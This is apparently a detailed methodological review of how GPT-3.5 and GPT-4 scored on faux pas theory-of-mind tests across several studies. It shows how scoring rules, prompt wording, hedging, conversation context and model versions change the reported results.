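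The likelihood version can't decide between them, because both predict a perfect score. Its result does rebut the claim that GPT-4 could not work out what the speaker knew. The stronger claim in this section's title, that GPT-4 had made the inference and would not commit to it, needs evidence from a task that does not ask for the inference. For example, a researcher could ask GPT-4 to continue the story after Jill mentions that she chose the curtains herself. If Lisa apologises in most continuations, that would suggest that GPT-4 makes the inference unprompted.

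In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues argue that success on the usual tests is not evidence of a causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour, which theory of mind is supposed to involve. (GPT-4o is a 2024 successor to GPT-4.) By their standard, even a model that chose "did not know" over "knew" 225 times in a row would still have to work out how Lisa's behaviour would change if she had known about the curtains, or if she had wanted to hurt Jill.

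## The third reading: GPT-4 is close to the adult human level

Holl-Etten and colleagues got a much more favourable result with the adult version of the faux pas test. GPT-4 scored 92%, compared with 95% for adults in an earlier study, and the researchers concluded that it was on a par with neurotypical adults.

The researchers ran the test for a practical reason. Autistic people often have trouble with faux pas, irony and sarcasm, and a language model could explain confusing conversations to them, but the researchers think it would first have to understand such conversations as well as a neurotypical adult does. They leave open whether GPT-4 really has theory of mind and say they are studying the quality of its "simulation" of social reasoning. This claim is more modest than those of the other two studies, and a high score on a clinical test supports it more directly.

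### Scores on the adult test

Each model took the test ten times in English and ten times in German. The two raters scored each faux pas story out of six and gave no points if the model had missed the faux pas. They settled their few disagreements by discussion.

| | Mean points per run | Standard deviation | Percentage of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 49.6 | 0.52 | 92% |
| GPT-4, German | 49.5 | 1.27 | 92% |
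| GPT-3.5, English | 45.2 | 1.87 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5, German | 43.3 | 4.16 | 80% |

The paper gives the maximum as 60 points, which would make GPT-4's English score 83%. Without the dropped restaurant story, the maximum is 54:

49.6 / (9 × 6) = 49.6 / 54 = 0.919

The human figure of 95% comes from *Animal faux pas* (Atherton and Cross, 2019), whose participants answered only the detection question. In the same study, people with many autistic traits scored 89%, lower than GPT-4 but higher than GPT-3.5.

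### Where GPT-4 lost points

GPT-4's English scores barely varied. Each run's score is a whole number, and the only ten whole numbers with a mean of 49.6 and a standard deviation of 0.52 are six 50s and four 49s. GPT-4 therefore lost four or five points in every run. Missing a faux pas loses six points, so GPT-4 must have detected all nine in every English run and made all its errors on the later questions.

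GPT-4's perfect detection is less impressive because the paper gives no results for the control stories. A model that always answered "yes" to the detection question would also detect every faux pas, as Flan-T5-large nearly did in the first study by Shapira and colleagues.

In both languages, GPT-4 scored exactly 50 out of 60 over ten runs on each of two stories. One is the story about Jill's curtains. In the other, Jake wins a story competition and tells Christine that all the other entries were terrible, not knowing that she had entered. These two stories account for 20 of the 44 points GPT-4 lost in English and 20 of the 45 it lost in German. The simplest explanation for losing exactly ten points on a story in ten runs is that GPT-4 got the same question wrong every time.

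The paper doesn't specify which question that was. It could be the belief question, since neither story states what the speaker knew. It could also be the question about why the speaker made the remark. Stone and Baron-Cohen describe a patient with a brain injury who answered that question wrongly, thinking Jake was "trying to put Christine down".

GPT-3.5 was also weak mainly on a few stories. It scored 35 out of 60 in English and 36 in German on a story in which Claire calls lawyers arrogant and greedy in front of Roger, whose wife is a lawyer. GPT-4 scored 52 and 53. In English, that story and one about an unwanted wedding present account for 32 of the 44 points separating the two models. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the apple pie story, 58 to 55.

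Despite the manual's advice, the paper does not report a separate score for each question. This matters most for the belief question, which GPT-4 answered 90 times in English. Depending on how many of the 44 lost points came from that question, GPT-4 got between 46 (51%) and all 90 of those answers right. Its total score of 92% therefore does not necessarily conflict with the much lower score from Strachan and colleagues, who counted only the belief question.

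### Uncertainty markers

The prompt asked for a single most likely answer, but many answers contained hedges such as "maybe". The raters counted the answers with at least one hedge.

GPT-3.5 hedged in 30% of its English answers and 35% of its German ones. GPT-4 scored higher on the test but hedged more, in 36% of its English answers and 42% of its German ones.

These rates include both hedged and non-committal answers, which the paper doesn't separate. "Lisa probably didn't know" contains a marker but still answers the belief question, whereas "it is unclear whether Lisa knew" doesn't answer it.

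It also doesn't show which questions' answers contained the markers. Two of the six questions ask what the reader thinks ("Why do you think he/she said it?" and "How do you think Helen felt?"), and "she was probably embarrassed" is a natural reply. For each of five of the nine stories, GPT-4's English answers contained exactly 20 markers over ten runs, an average of two per run. We would expect this if GPT-4 routinely hedged on those two questions, but other patterns could produce the same count.

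The percentages for individual stories are unreliable because the paper's table uses two different denominators. In German, GPT-4 used 30 markers for the story about a surprise party and 29 for a story about a new boy at school, but the table gives these as 38% and 48%. The first percentage is out of 80 answers and the second is out of 60. Ten runs of the six scored questions make 60 answers, and the two factual control questions bring the total to 80.

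The overall range of 30 to 42% assumes six answers per story. If the raters also counted markers in the answers to the two control questions, the correct range would be 22 to 31%.

There is no human figure for hedging on the faux pas test. The closest comparison comes from another test in the study, the Story Comprehension Test, which involves explaining why a character said or did something. Adults and adolescents in the researchers' earlier work used hedging markers in about 6% of their answers. GPT-4 used them in 30% of its answers in English and 27% in German, and GPT-3.5 used them in 14% in English and 50% in German.

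Holl-Etten and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 hedged more because OpenAI wanted its models to be open about uncertainty, though they accept that the hedging may just be stylistic. Either way, they see it as a problem for an assistive tool, because autistic users would benefit most from clear answers but would have to judge for themselves whether a hedged explanation was plausible.

### A harder test of hurtful remarks

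The same models also took the Social Stories Questionnaire. *Empathising and Systemising in Adults with and without Asperger Syndrome* (Lawson, Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright, 2004) introduced it because measuring differences between typical adults required less obvious faux pas. Otherwise, nearly all of them might get top marks.

The questionnaire has ten stories, each in three sections. Ten of the 30 sections contain a blatantly upsetting remark, ten contain a subtly upsetting one and ten contain none. The reader decides whether each section contains an upsetting remark and, if so, picks it out. Each upsetting remark correctly identified earns a point, and random guessing would score about 2.5 out of 20.

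| | Blatant (of 10) | Subtle (of 10) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, German | 9.9 | 3.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4, English | 9.1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5, German | 4.8 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| GPT-3.5, English | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Women | | | 13.6 |
| Men | | | 12.0 |
| Men with Asperger syndrome | | | 9.2 |

(The paper gives GPT-3.5's averages for subtle remarks as 1.5 and 1.0. Those figures don't add up to its totals, apparently because they leave out runs in which it found no subtle remarks. The table uses the total minus the blatant score.)

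GPT-4's totals of 63% in English and 67% in German fall between the averages for men and women. GPT-3.5, at 20 to 28%, did far worse than any human group. GPT-3.5 had scored at least 80% on the faux pas test, so a high score there does not guarantee much skill at noticing hurtful remarks.

GPT-4 found nearly every blatant remark but only about a third of the subtle ones. Lawson and colleagues report only total scores for people, so we can't tell whether typical adults also find the subtle remarks harder.

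This supports only part of the favourable reading. The questionnaire covers whether a remark could upset someone, not what the speaker knew, which is what GPT-4 had trouble with in the study by Strachan and colleagues. In one of the blatant examples, Kate sees her friend Linda for the first time in five years and says "there are a few more lines on that face than I remember." A reader can spot the insult without working out whether Kate was unaware of anything.

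The scoring also ignores false alarms, so a model could pick out a remark in all ten harmless sections without losing a point. The paper doesn't report how often GPT did so. Lawson and colleagues did at least check that none of their human participants consistently answered "yes".

The German results are some evidence against simple memorisation. Two master's students translated the questionnaire for the study because no validated German version existed. Their wording is unlikely to have been in GPT's training data, yet both models did better in German than in English. The models could still have learned something from the English original.

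Language made a bigger difference on the Story Comprehension Test. On the same seven stories, GPT-4 scored 88% in German and 64% in English, while GPT-3.5 scored 56% in both. Adults in the earlier work averaged 64% and adolescents 50%, so GPT-4 was well above the adult average in German and level with it in English. The researchers have no explanation for why GPT-4 did better in German, since they would expect the opposite of a model trained mostly on English.

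### Four proposed explanations for the higher score

Holl-Etten and colleagues compare their 92% with the 60% that they attribute to Strachan and colleagues and suggest four reasons for the difference:

1. Their prompt told GPT how to answer, while the earlier one only described the task.
2. They asked six scored questions per story instead of four.
3. They recorded uncertainty separately instead of marking uncertain answers as wrong, though they acknowledge that more lenient marking had made little difference in the earlier study.
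4. They tested GPT-4 later, when it might have had more training data, particularly in English. They add that their German score was also well above the earlier result.

The first explanation is difficult to test because the paper doesn't include the faux pas prompt. Its appendix contains only the prompt for the Story Comprehension Test, which doesn't match the description of the faux pas prompt. The Story Comprehension prompt asks for a single most likely answer, but it also asks GPT to be "as precise and detailed as possible" rather than brief, and it doesn't mention taking the characters' perspective. Other researchers would have to guess the wording of the faux pas prompt to repeat the test.

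## How scoring rules turn the same answers into different scores

Holl-Etten and colleagues asked more questions about each story than earlier researchers did and scored hedged answers differently. The published figures are detailed enough to show how much such scoring choices matter.

| Study | Version and stories | Scoring rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues, faux pas paper | Children's, 10 | All questions right | 30% (ChatGPT) | Not tested | 82% (children aged 9–11) |
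| Shapira and colleagues, *Clever Hans* | New stories, 22 and 22 controls | All questions right | 25% | 27% | None |
| The same answers | The same stories | Point per question | 73% | 74% | None |
| Strachan and colleagues | Children's, 10 | Belief question right | About 10% | About 50% | About 90% (adults) |
| Holl-Etten and colleagues, English | Adult, 9 | Point per question, if detection is right | 84% | 92% | 95% (adults, detection question only) |

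The scores from Strachan and colleagues are estimates based on the models' distance from the human score, which differs between write-ups. The article puts GPT-4 0.40 below people, while *Decoding Minds*, a doctoral thesis by team member Albergo, puts it 0.50 below. That is a difference of one story on a ten-story test, so GPT-4's typical score may have been nearer 40%.

The human scores also come from different rules, and Holl-Etten and colleagues have no human score under their own six-question rule. Their 95% for adults is based on the detection question alone. By that measure, GPT-4 would have scored 100% on the English faux pas stories.

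*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large set of theory of mind questions for comparing language models, gives average scores over eight different tasks. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 averaged 75.3%, and people averaged 85.4%. These averages don't belong in the table because they don't show how GPT-4 or people did on the faux pas task, though the ten models in the study did relatively well on it.

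### A worked example

Suppose a model reads ten faux pas stories and answers six questions about each. It gets five of the questions right for every story and the belief question right for six of the stories.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-only | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| All-questions | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Point-per-question | (50 + 6) / 60 | 93% |

Belief-only and all-questions scoring agree here because the model makes no other mistakes. Point-per-question scoring gives the belief question only a sixth of the weight. If *b* is the accuracy on the belief question, *a* the average accuracy on the others and *n* the number of questions, the score is:

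((*n* − 1) × *a* + *b*) / *n*

A model that always got the belief question wrong but answered the other five questions correctly would still score 5/6, or 83%, within a point of GPT-3.5's 84% in the table. Improving from 60% to 100% on the belief question would add less than seven points to the overall score.

The number of questions has little effect on the score once a team counts them all. Holl-Etten and colleagues suggest that asking six scored questions instead of four might help to explain their higher result. In the example, the formula gives (3 + 0.6)/4, or 90%, for four questions and 93% for six. Nearly all of the rise from 60% comes from counting the easier questions at all.

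A task can also leave out the belief question. *CogToM* (2026), a newer set of theory of mind tasks, describes its faux pas task as identifying the inappropriate language in a story. The model in the example would score 100% on this task.

### The same calculation on real answers

Real models make mistakes on several questions, so all-questions scoring gives a lower result than belief-only scoring. The all-questions score can't be higher than the accuracy on the question the model answers least accurately, or lower than 100% minus the sum of the error rates. Where it falls between those limits depends on whether the mistakes occur in the same stories.

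Shapira and colleagues published an accuracy for each question, so anyone can rescore their models under the other two rules. For the ten faux pas stories, the first column below gives their own score, the second gives the accuracy on the belief question, and the third gives the plain average of the four accuracies.

| Model | All-questions | Belief-only | Point-per-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | 40% | 70% | 77.5% |
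| Flan-T5-xxl | 40% | 70% | 72.5% |
| ChatGPT | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-3 | 30% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Flan-T5-large | 20% | 40% | 67.5% |
| T5-11b | 10% | 50% | 70% |

T5-11b got one story fully right and ChatGPT got three, yet they are only five points apart under point-per-question scoring. The ranking also changes with the scoring rule. ChatGPT is behind Flan-T5-xxl under the strictest rule, level with it on the belief question and ahead of it on points. T5-11b overtakes Flan-T5-large once partly correct stories earn credit. With ten stories and one run, none of these differences between models means much, but the scores in each row come from the same answers and differ only because of the scoring rule.

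Including the control stories would raise ChatGPT's average to 86% over all twenty stories, because it averaged 97.5% across the four questions on the controls. The same 80 answers can therefore produce a reported score of 30% or 86%.

The rule that Holl-Etten and colleagues used is stricter than a plain average, because a model gets no points for a story unless it detects the faux pas. ChatGPT detected six out of ten, so under this rule it could have scored at most 24 of the 40 points. It made other mistakes on three of those six stories, at most six in total, so it would have scored 18 to 21 points, or roughly 45 to 53%, instead of 75%. The rule does not lower GPT-4's score in the English runs, since GPT-4 never missed a faux pas there.

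### What GPT-4's 92% leaves open

Holl-Etten and colleagues report the points for each story but not the accuracy for each question. We can use those points to calculate the range of possible scores under each of the other two rules. The ranges that follow are our calculations and don't appear in the paper.

In English, GPT-4 lost 44 points, so it could have answered the belief question correctly in anywhere from 46 of 90 attempts (51%) to all 90. GPT-3.5 lost 88 points. That total alone would allow as few as two correct belief answers out of 90 (2%), but the totals for individual stories raise the minimum to 30%. The belief question can account for at most ten lost points per story over ten runs. GPT-3.5 lost 25 points on the story about lawyers, so at least 15 of those came from other questions. Applying the same limit to every story gives a maximum of 63 wrong belief answers.

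| Model and language | Published score | Possible belief-only score | Possible all-questions score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 92% | 51–100% | 51–87% |
| GPT-4, German | 92% | 50–100% | 50–88% |
| GPT-3.5, English | 84% | 30–100% | 30–79% |
| GPT-3.5, German | 80% | 20–100% | 20–77% |

The upper limits in the last column assume that the mistakes fall in as few attempts as the totals allow. For GPT-4 in English, this would require attempts in which it noticed the faux pas but got all five remaining questions wrong, including who made the remark. That isn't very plausible, so its true all-questions score was probably well below 87%.

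On two stories, Jill's curtains and the story competition, GPT-4 apparently missed the same question in every run, which is the best clue to what went wrong. If it missed the belief question in both stories, its belief accuracy in English was between 51% and 78%. If it missed some other question, the range is 73% to 100%. Whichever question it missed, it would have failed both stories in all ten runs under all-questions scoring. It also lost at least two more points in every run, so it would have failed at least one more story each time, leaving an all-questions score of at most two-thirds.

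GPT-3.5 lost almost exactly as many points as GPT-4 on the same stories, however. On both the curtains story and the competition story, it scored 49 in English and 50 in German, while GPT-4 scored 50 each time. GPT-3.5 is the weaker model, so such similar losses may come from the question or the marking guide, for example if the expected answer doesn't quite fit the question. Only the marks for each question could show whether these losses reflect anything about the models' social understanding.

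### Could scoring explain the whole gap?

The calculation can also be run in the other direction, on the answers that Strachan and colleagues collected. GPT-4 got the belief question right at most 45% of the time over their 15 stories. If it got everything else right, which fits their description of its answers, scoring one point per question would have given it about 86% on their four questions and about 91% on a six-question test. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5, which got the belief question right about 10% of the time, would have scored about 78% and 85%.

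Those six-question scores are almost the same as the 92% and 84% in the later study. The two teams may have seen the same behaviour and scored it differently, but the similar numbers alone don't establish this.

This is barely possible for GPT-4. Its belief accuracy in the later study would have to be at the very bottom of the range, and nearly all the lost points would have to come from that one question. The pattern across stories is at least compatible with this. GPT-4 always got some stories right, as it did in the earlier study. It scored a perfect 60 on two stories in both languages, so it must have answered the belief question correctly in all 40 of those attempts.

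For GPT-3.5, the match is a coincidence. Its belief accuracy in English was about 10% in the earlier study and at least 30% in the later one, even on the least favourable reading of every story. The way the teams added up their marks can't account for that difference, so something else must have changed, such as the stories, the wording of the questions, the instructions or the standard for accepting an answer.

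### Rescoring one team's answers

To check how much their result depended on the scoring, Strachan and colleagues rescored the faux pas answers under the original all-questions rule and compared the models with people again.

| Model | Difference from people, all-questions scoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.13 higher | 0.00 to 0.33 higher |
| GPT-4 | 0.27 lower | 0.13 to 0.60 lower |
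| GPT-3.5 | 0.67 lower | 0.47 to 0.80 lower |

The order stayed the same, and all three differences were still statistically significant. The gaps for the two GPT models were smaller than the 0.40 and 0.80 in the main analysis because the human scores fell. This was mostly because some people answered "no" to the detection question. The models' scores could not have risen, because the belief question is one of the four, so a model can never score higher under the all-questions rule than under the belief-only rule.

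The gap may have narrowed partly because the two comparisons used different sets of stories. The main comparison used the ten published stories, so a typical difference there is usually a multiple of 1/10. The new differences are multiples of 1/15, which suggests that they also cover the five new stories.

The models' scores barely changed when the other three questions counted, so GPT-4 nearly always answered those questions correctly on the stories where it got the belief question right. This resembles the worked example, in which the belief question alone decides whether a story passes. In the first study by Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, ChatGPT scored 70% on the belief question, but mistakes on other questions lowered its overall score to 30%.

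The team also dropped the story about Alice and Emma's writing competition, whose belief question has two defensible answers, and found the same overall pattern.

### Giving credit for hedged answers

In another rescoring, Strachan and colleagues gave credit for merely mentioning that the speaker might not have known. This changed how each answer was judged but barely raised the scores.

Most of the rejected answers gave no hint of the right explanation, so a marker who forgave hedging but still looked for that explanation would have rejected them too. This weakens the suggestion by Holl-Etten and colleagues that their result was higher partly because they treated uncertainty more leniently.

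An even more lenient rule would have had an enormous effect, because almost none of the wrong answers stated that the speaker knew.

| What counts as correct on the belief question | Correct answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together |
|---|---|
| Only a clear "no" | 101 of 450 (22%) |
| Also answers that mention "no" as a possibility | Slightly more |
| Anything except "yes, the speaker knew" | 448 of 450 (99.6%) |

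The last row is a calculation rather than a rule the team tried. It shows that scoring "it is unclear" differently can change the result more than switching between belief-only, all-questions and point-per-question scoring.

Holl-Etten and colleagues don't explain how their raters marked a reply that never reached a conclusion. Their prompt asked for a single most likely answer, so such replies may have been rare. But if the raters accepted some, that would help explain how GPT-3.5 scored above 30% on the belief question.

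### Agreement between markers

Careless or inconsistent marking could also produce conflicting scores, but the agreement figures make it an unlikely cause.

| Study | Who marked | Initial agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Two people marked the answers | 82–100% |
| Strachan and colleagues | One person per test, with a second marking 20% of sessions | Over 95% across the tests |
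| Holl-Etten and colleagues | Two people marked everything | Kappa of 0.91–0.97 |

Kappa is a stricter measure than a percentage because it subtracts the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two markers who each accept 92% of answers would agree about 85% of the time by chance. At that acceptance rate, a kappa of 0.91 requires them to agree on almost 99% of answers. If they each accept half, chance agreement is 50%, and 82% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.64. The lower end of the range for Shapira and colleagues is therefore noticeably weaker than the other two results. But their marking also included judgements, such as whether a reply was persuasive, that leave more room for dispute than a forced "yes" or "no".

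None of these agreement figures is specific to the belief question. The 95% covers all the tests that Strachan and colleagues ran, and agreement was lowest on the strange stories, at over 88%. The kappa values cover three tests and the uncertainty markers. Even so, the disagreements are far too few to turn a score of about 50% into one of 92%.

High agreement within a team shows that its members applied the same standard, but another team could have used a different one. Two raters who both accept "it is unclear" will agree perfectly, as will two who both reject it. None of the three studies had its markers score another team's answers.

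### A direct test of the scoring explanation

Researchers could settle how much of the disagreement comes from scoring if they applied all three rules to one set of answers and published the mark for every question. The marks would need to distinguish a clear "no", a tentative "no" and a refusal to choose. The set should include control stories and people's answers to the same questions, so that researchers can also calculate the human score under each rule.

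Strachan and colleagues have already published the full text of their models' and participants' answers, along with the marks, so another team could award points for all four questions without running GPT-4 again. Holl-Etten and colleagues could make the reverse rescoring possible by publishing the number of correct answers to each of their six questions.

If GPT-4's belief score in the later study was near 51%, the two teams found much the same weakness, and the 92% mostly reflects the easier questions. If the belief score was near 100% with non-committal replies marked wrong, GPT-4 answered differently in the two studies, and the difference would have to come from what the researchers asked it or which version they tested.

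## How the question is put, and to which model

In April 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a neutral introduction, put no limits on how it answered, and found a score of about 50%. In November, Holl-Etten and colleagues told it to settle on one answer and found a score of 92%, but they may also have used a newer version. Because the instructions and the date both changed, we can't tell from these two studies which of them mattered. Other results from 2023 suggest that the instructions mattered much more.

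### The instructions side by side

The table compares the instructions in the three clinical studies with those that Chen, Wu and colleagues used for *ToMBench*, which has its own multiple-choice faux pas task.

| Study | Instruction about the answer | Options for a model that finds the story unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Strachan and colleagues | None, only a description of the task | Say that it is unclear |
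| Shapira and colleagues | "Yes" or "No" only, without explanations | Give the most probable answer |
| Holl-Etten and colleagues | The single most likely answer, brief and precise, from the characters' point of view | Give the most likely answer, perhaps with a "maybe" |
| Chen and colleagues | Only the letter of the most likely option | Pick a letter at random |

A neutral introduction doesn't specify whether the belief question is about what the story establishes or what is likely. The other instructions all specify that it is about what is likely, and this is probably the most important thing they have in common.

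Prompts that tell a model to choose an answer differ in what else they restrict. Shapira and colleagues banned explanations, which left a model no room to hedge. Holl-Etten and colleagues still allowed whole sentences, and GPT-4 kept using words such as "maybe", so an instruction to choose evidently doesn't stop a model from sounding unsure.

No team tested these elements one at a time, and Holl-Etten and colleagues give no scores for their pilot runs. We therefore don't know how much their instructions raised the score, or which part of the instructions was responsible.

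Under the *ToMBench* instructions, a model that finds too little information in the story should "randomly output one of" the letters A to D. The belief question in the published example has only two options, so a letter chosen at random from four would be right a quarter of the time, while a guess between "knows" and "does not know" would be right half the time. Even a multiple-choice format can therefore penalise a very cautious model, though there is no evidence that GPT-4 often chose letters at random.

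### Free and forced answers to the same stories

The ten published children's stories allow a rough comparison between free and forced answers. ChatGPT answered seven of the ten belief questions correctly when Shapira and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5, which was the model behind ChatGPT, got about one in ten right when Strachan and colleagues let it answer freely.

The gap is too large for the small number of stories to explain. The exact 95% confidence interval for a score of seven out of ten is 35% to 93%, well above GPT-3.5's 10%.

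Some of ChatGPT's seven correct answers may have been luck, but its results on the control stories make that less likely. Guessing yes or no at random would get seven or more out of ten right about 17% of the time, whereas a model that answers "it is unclear" never gets a point by luck. ChatGPT also got nine of the ten belief questions about the control stories right, for a total of 16 out of 20, and random guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. Nor can it have given the same answer every time, since many of the controls call for a "yes".

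The two studies also differed in other ways:

- Shapira and colleagues tested ChatGPT when the website was still the only way to use it, before the programming version of March 2023. The other team tested GPT-3.5 in April, so OpenAI could have updated the model in between.
- ChatGPT took the test once, one question at a time, while GPT-3.5 took it 15 times and received all four questions together.
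- Only Strachan and colleagues accepted either answer about Alice and Emma's competition, which should have helped GPT-3.5 and so can't explain its lower score.

Strachan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because the same team tried both wordings. When they asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know the fact that made the remark offensive, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 0.1 to about 0.9 within weeks. An unannounced update could have contributed, but only if it happened to arrive in those weeks and fix this particular problem. The wording of the question can therefore change the score by most of the scale's range, which is more than enough to account for the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-3.5.

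### What the model can see of its earlier answers

A chatbot's answer also depends on what is already in the conversation. ChatGPT's score of 0.9 on the control stories, where most other models scored zero, turned out to depend on this.

Shapira and colleagues sent GPT-3 each question without its earlier replies. In control stories, the question about what a character should not have said came without GPT-3's previous answer that nobody had said anything wrong. Its contradictory answers came from separate requests, so they are weaker evidence of confusion than they look. ChatGPT was tested in a chat window, so its input included its earlier "no".

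The team discovered that this explained ChatGPT's advantage only after submitting the paper, when they could call the model directly as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. They report it in a footnote, without new scores. But if ChatGPT had got every identification question about the control stories wrong, as the other models did, all-questions scoring would have reduced its score from 0.9 to zero, so the chat window alone could account for the whole score.

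Strachan and colleagues worried that a long chat might make a model perform worse, so they checked whether scores changed with a story's position in the test.

GPT-3.5's faux pas scores fell steeply as it went through the list of stories, while GPT-4's scores did not fall on any of the tests the researchers checked. In their regression, each step down the list reduced GPT-3.5's odds of a correct answer by about 39% (a slope of −0.49). GPT-3.5 may have been copying its own earlier mistakes, but the stories were in a fixed order, so the later ones may have been harder.

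To find out, the team collected new GPT-3.5 sessions with the stories in random order. The slope was now −0.01, effectively flat, so the decline had come from the stories themselves. The first story was probably responsible. The supplement lists the Alice and Emma story, which has two acceptable answers, as item 1, so GPT-3.5 started with an easy story and then nearly always hedged on the other nine.

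On the irony test, the same check found that GPT-3.5 improved as the session went on, even when the items were in random order. Its odds of a correct answer rose by about 45% with each item. Earlier messages can therefore affect a score, though they don't explain the decline on the faux pas test.

A flat slope also doesn't rule out a habit that starts with the first reply. If GPT-4 answered "it is unclear" once and then reused the phrase, its scores would be low throughout, with hardly any trend. Holl-Etten and colleagues' published script appears to send each spreadsheet entry on its own, so in November GPT-4 probably did not have its earlier hedges in context, which is another uncontrolled difference between the two studies. Strachan and colleagues used a fresh chat for each item in a follow-up with modified false belief stories, and the same precaution would work for faux pas tests.

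### Websites, settings and repeats

On a chat website, the company chooses the model version, the amount of randomness in the answers and any hidden instructions that precede the user's message. The programming interface gives researchers much more control over all three.

Randomness matters most when a team runs the test only once. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each belief question correctly. On one pass through ten stories, it would score 50% or less about 15% of the time, and 90% or more about as often. ChatGPT's score of 0.7 is therefore a rough estimate, while the averages over 10 or 15 runs are much steadier.

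Randomness can't explain the dispute over GPT-4, though. Its scores hardly varied across the ten English runs in November, and the 15 sessions in April would have averaged out most of the random variation, so whatever made the two results differ affected nearly every run.

It is harder to tell whether using the website or the programming interface affected the scores. OpenAI's hidden instructions could have made GPT-4 more cautious in April, but nobody ran the same faux pas questions through both at the same time. The footnote about ChatGPT is the closest thing to such a comparison, and it attributes the difference to the message history.

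### Which GPT-3.5 and which GPT-4?

"GPT-4" refers to a series of models. OpenAI identifies fixed versions, or snapshots, by date, so GPT-4-0613 is the version of 13 June 2023. An undated name means whichever version OpenAI currently offers under it.

| Study | Date of testing | Access | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues, faux pas paper | Before the programming version of March 2023 | Website | ChatGPT as it then was |
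| *Clever Hans* | 2023 | Fixed versions | March 2023 snapshots |
| Strachan and colleagues | April 2023 | Website | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they then were |
| Holl-Etten and colleagues | November 2023 | Programming interface | "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4", undated |
| Chen and colleagues | After the November 2023 release | Programming interface | June and November 2023 snapshots |

GPT-4 had been out for only weeks in April 2023, so the website version was presumably close to the March snapshot. The undated model names in the November study could have referred to the June snapshots or to the ones OpenAI announced that month. *ToMBench* covers both sets of snapshots.

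### The same faux pas questions for four versions

The faux pas task in *ToMBench* has 140 stories with four questions each, or 560 questions. The questions follow the pattern of the children's test. In the published example, the detection and belief questions offer two options, and the identification and comprehension questions offer four. If the other stories use the same format, random guessing would score 37.5%.

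Chen and colleagues wrote new stories in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English and checked the translations by hand. The human score comes from twenty graduate students, who were tested only on the Chinese version. The scores below are for prompts that asked for an answer without reasoning.

| | Questions right, Chinese | Questions right, English | Whole stories right, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
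| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 66.8% | 67.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 68.8% | 72.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 76.6% | 71.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 78.6% | 75.0% | 46.4% |
| People | 80.4% | Not tested | 47.1% |

Both models improved between June and November, but only by 2 to 5.5 percentage points on individual questions. With 560 questions, a change of two or three points could be chance. However, the November snapshot did better than the June one in all eight comparisons (two models, two languages and two prompts), including those in which Chen and colleagues had the models reason step by step.

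The earlier *Clever Hans* results are consistent with slow change. *Clever Hans* used a different set of faux pas stories, also with restricted answers, and the March snapshots answered 73% and 74% of the questions correctly. Scores for individual questions from three sets of 2023 snapshots therefore all fall between 67% and 79%, though the two tests are too different to show a trend from March to June.

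The students answered every question correctly for only 66 of the 140 stories, and GPT-4's November version did so for 65. Typically developing children averaged 82% on the published stories when scored the same way, so the new stories are either harder or less clear.

The published example suggests that some questions are less clear. It closely follows the story about Alice and Emma, with two pupils called Xiao Hong and Xiao Ming. The remark is awkward because Xiao Ming was away when the school announced the results. But the belief question is whether Xiao Hong knew how badly Xiao Ming wanted to win, a different fact that readers can't determine from the story. The item writers agreed on 98.2% of the faux pas answers after discussing their disagreements, but the students had no such help.

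### Why were the multiple-choice scores so high?

Chen and colleagues attribute the models' high faux pas scores partly to the "notable number" of true-or-false questions, which make the task easier. The guessing rate supports this, since it is higher than the 25% expected if every question had four options.

The format also rules out hedging, which had lost GPT-4 most of its points. On *ToMBench*, GPT-4's November version came within 1.8 points of people on faux pas questions in Chinese, compared with an average gap of 10.1 points over all eight tasks. It did better relative to people only on false beliefs, where it outscored them. GPT-4's failures on faux pas tests that allow hedging are therefore probably due more to the answer format than to trouble with faux pas.

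This also limits the use of *ToMBench* as evidence about changes during 2023. Because it forbids non-committal answers, it can show that GPT-4's choices changed little, but not whether GPT-4 became more willing to choose when not required to. Between April and November, OpenAI could have changed how much GPT-4 hedged without much effect on its multiple-choice score. GPT-4 often expressed uncertainty in November, but that is only weak evidence against a dramatic change in its hedging.

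LLaMA2, Meta's open model, shows even more clearly how much the format matters. In the supplement by Strachan and colleagues, the medium-sized, 13-billion-parameter version scored only about 0.05 below the largest one, which was nearly perfect. This implies a score of about 95% with free answers, far above GPT-4's. On *ToMBench*, the same version fell well behind GPT-4, answering only 58% of the English faux pas questions correctly and getting just 7% of whole stories right.

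Meta published the LLaMA2 models for anyone to download, so an unannounced update can't explain the reversal. The comparison shows that a model's rank on one faux pas test is a poor guide to its rank on another. It doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because the stories, the format and the scoring all changed at once, and the high score came from a test on which "no" was always an acceptable answer to the belief question.

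### Thinking step by step

*ToMBench* provides the best direct evidence on prompts because it compared two of them using the same stories, answer options and model snapshots. One prompt asked only for the letter of the answer, and the other told the model to reason step by step first.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning almost never helped with theory of mind. This is roughly true of individual faux pas questions, where its effect on the GPT models ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 3.9, but their appendix reports a much larger effect on whole stories.

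| Whole stories right, Chinese | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 14.3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 41.4% | 37.1% |
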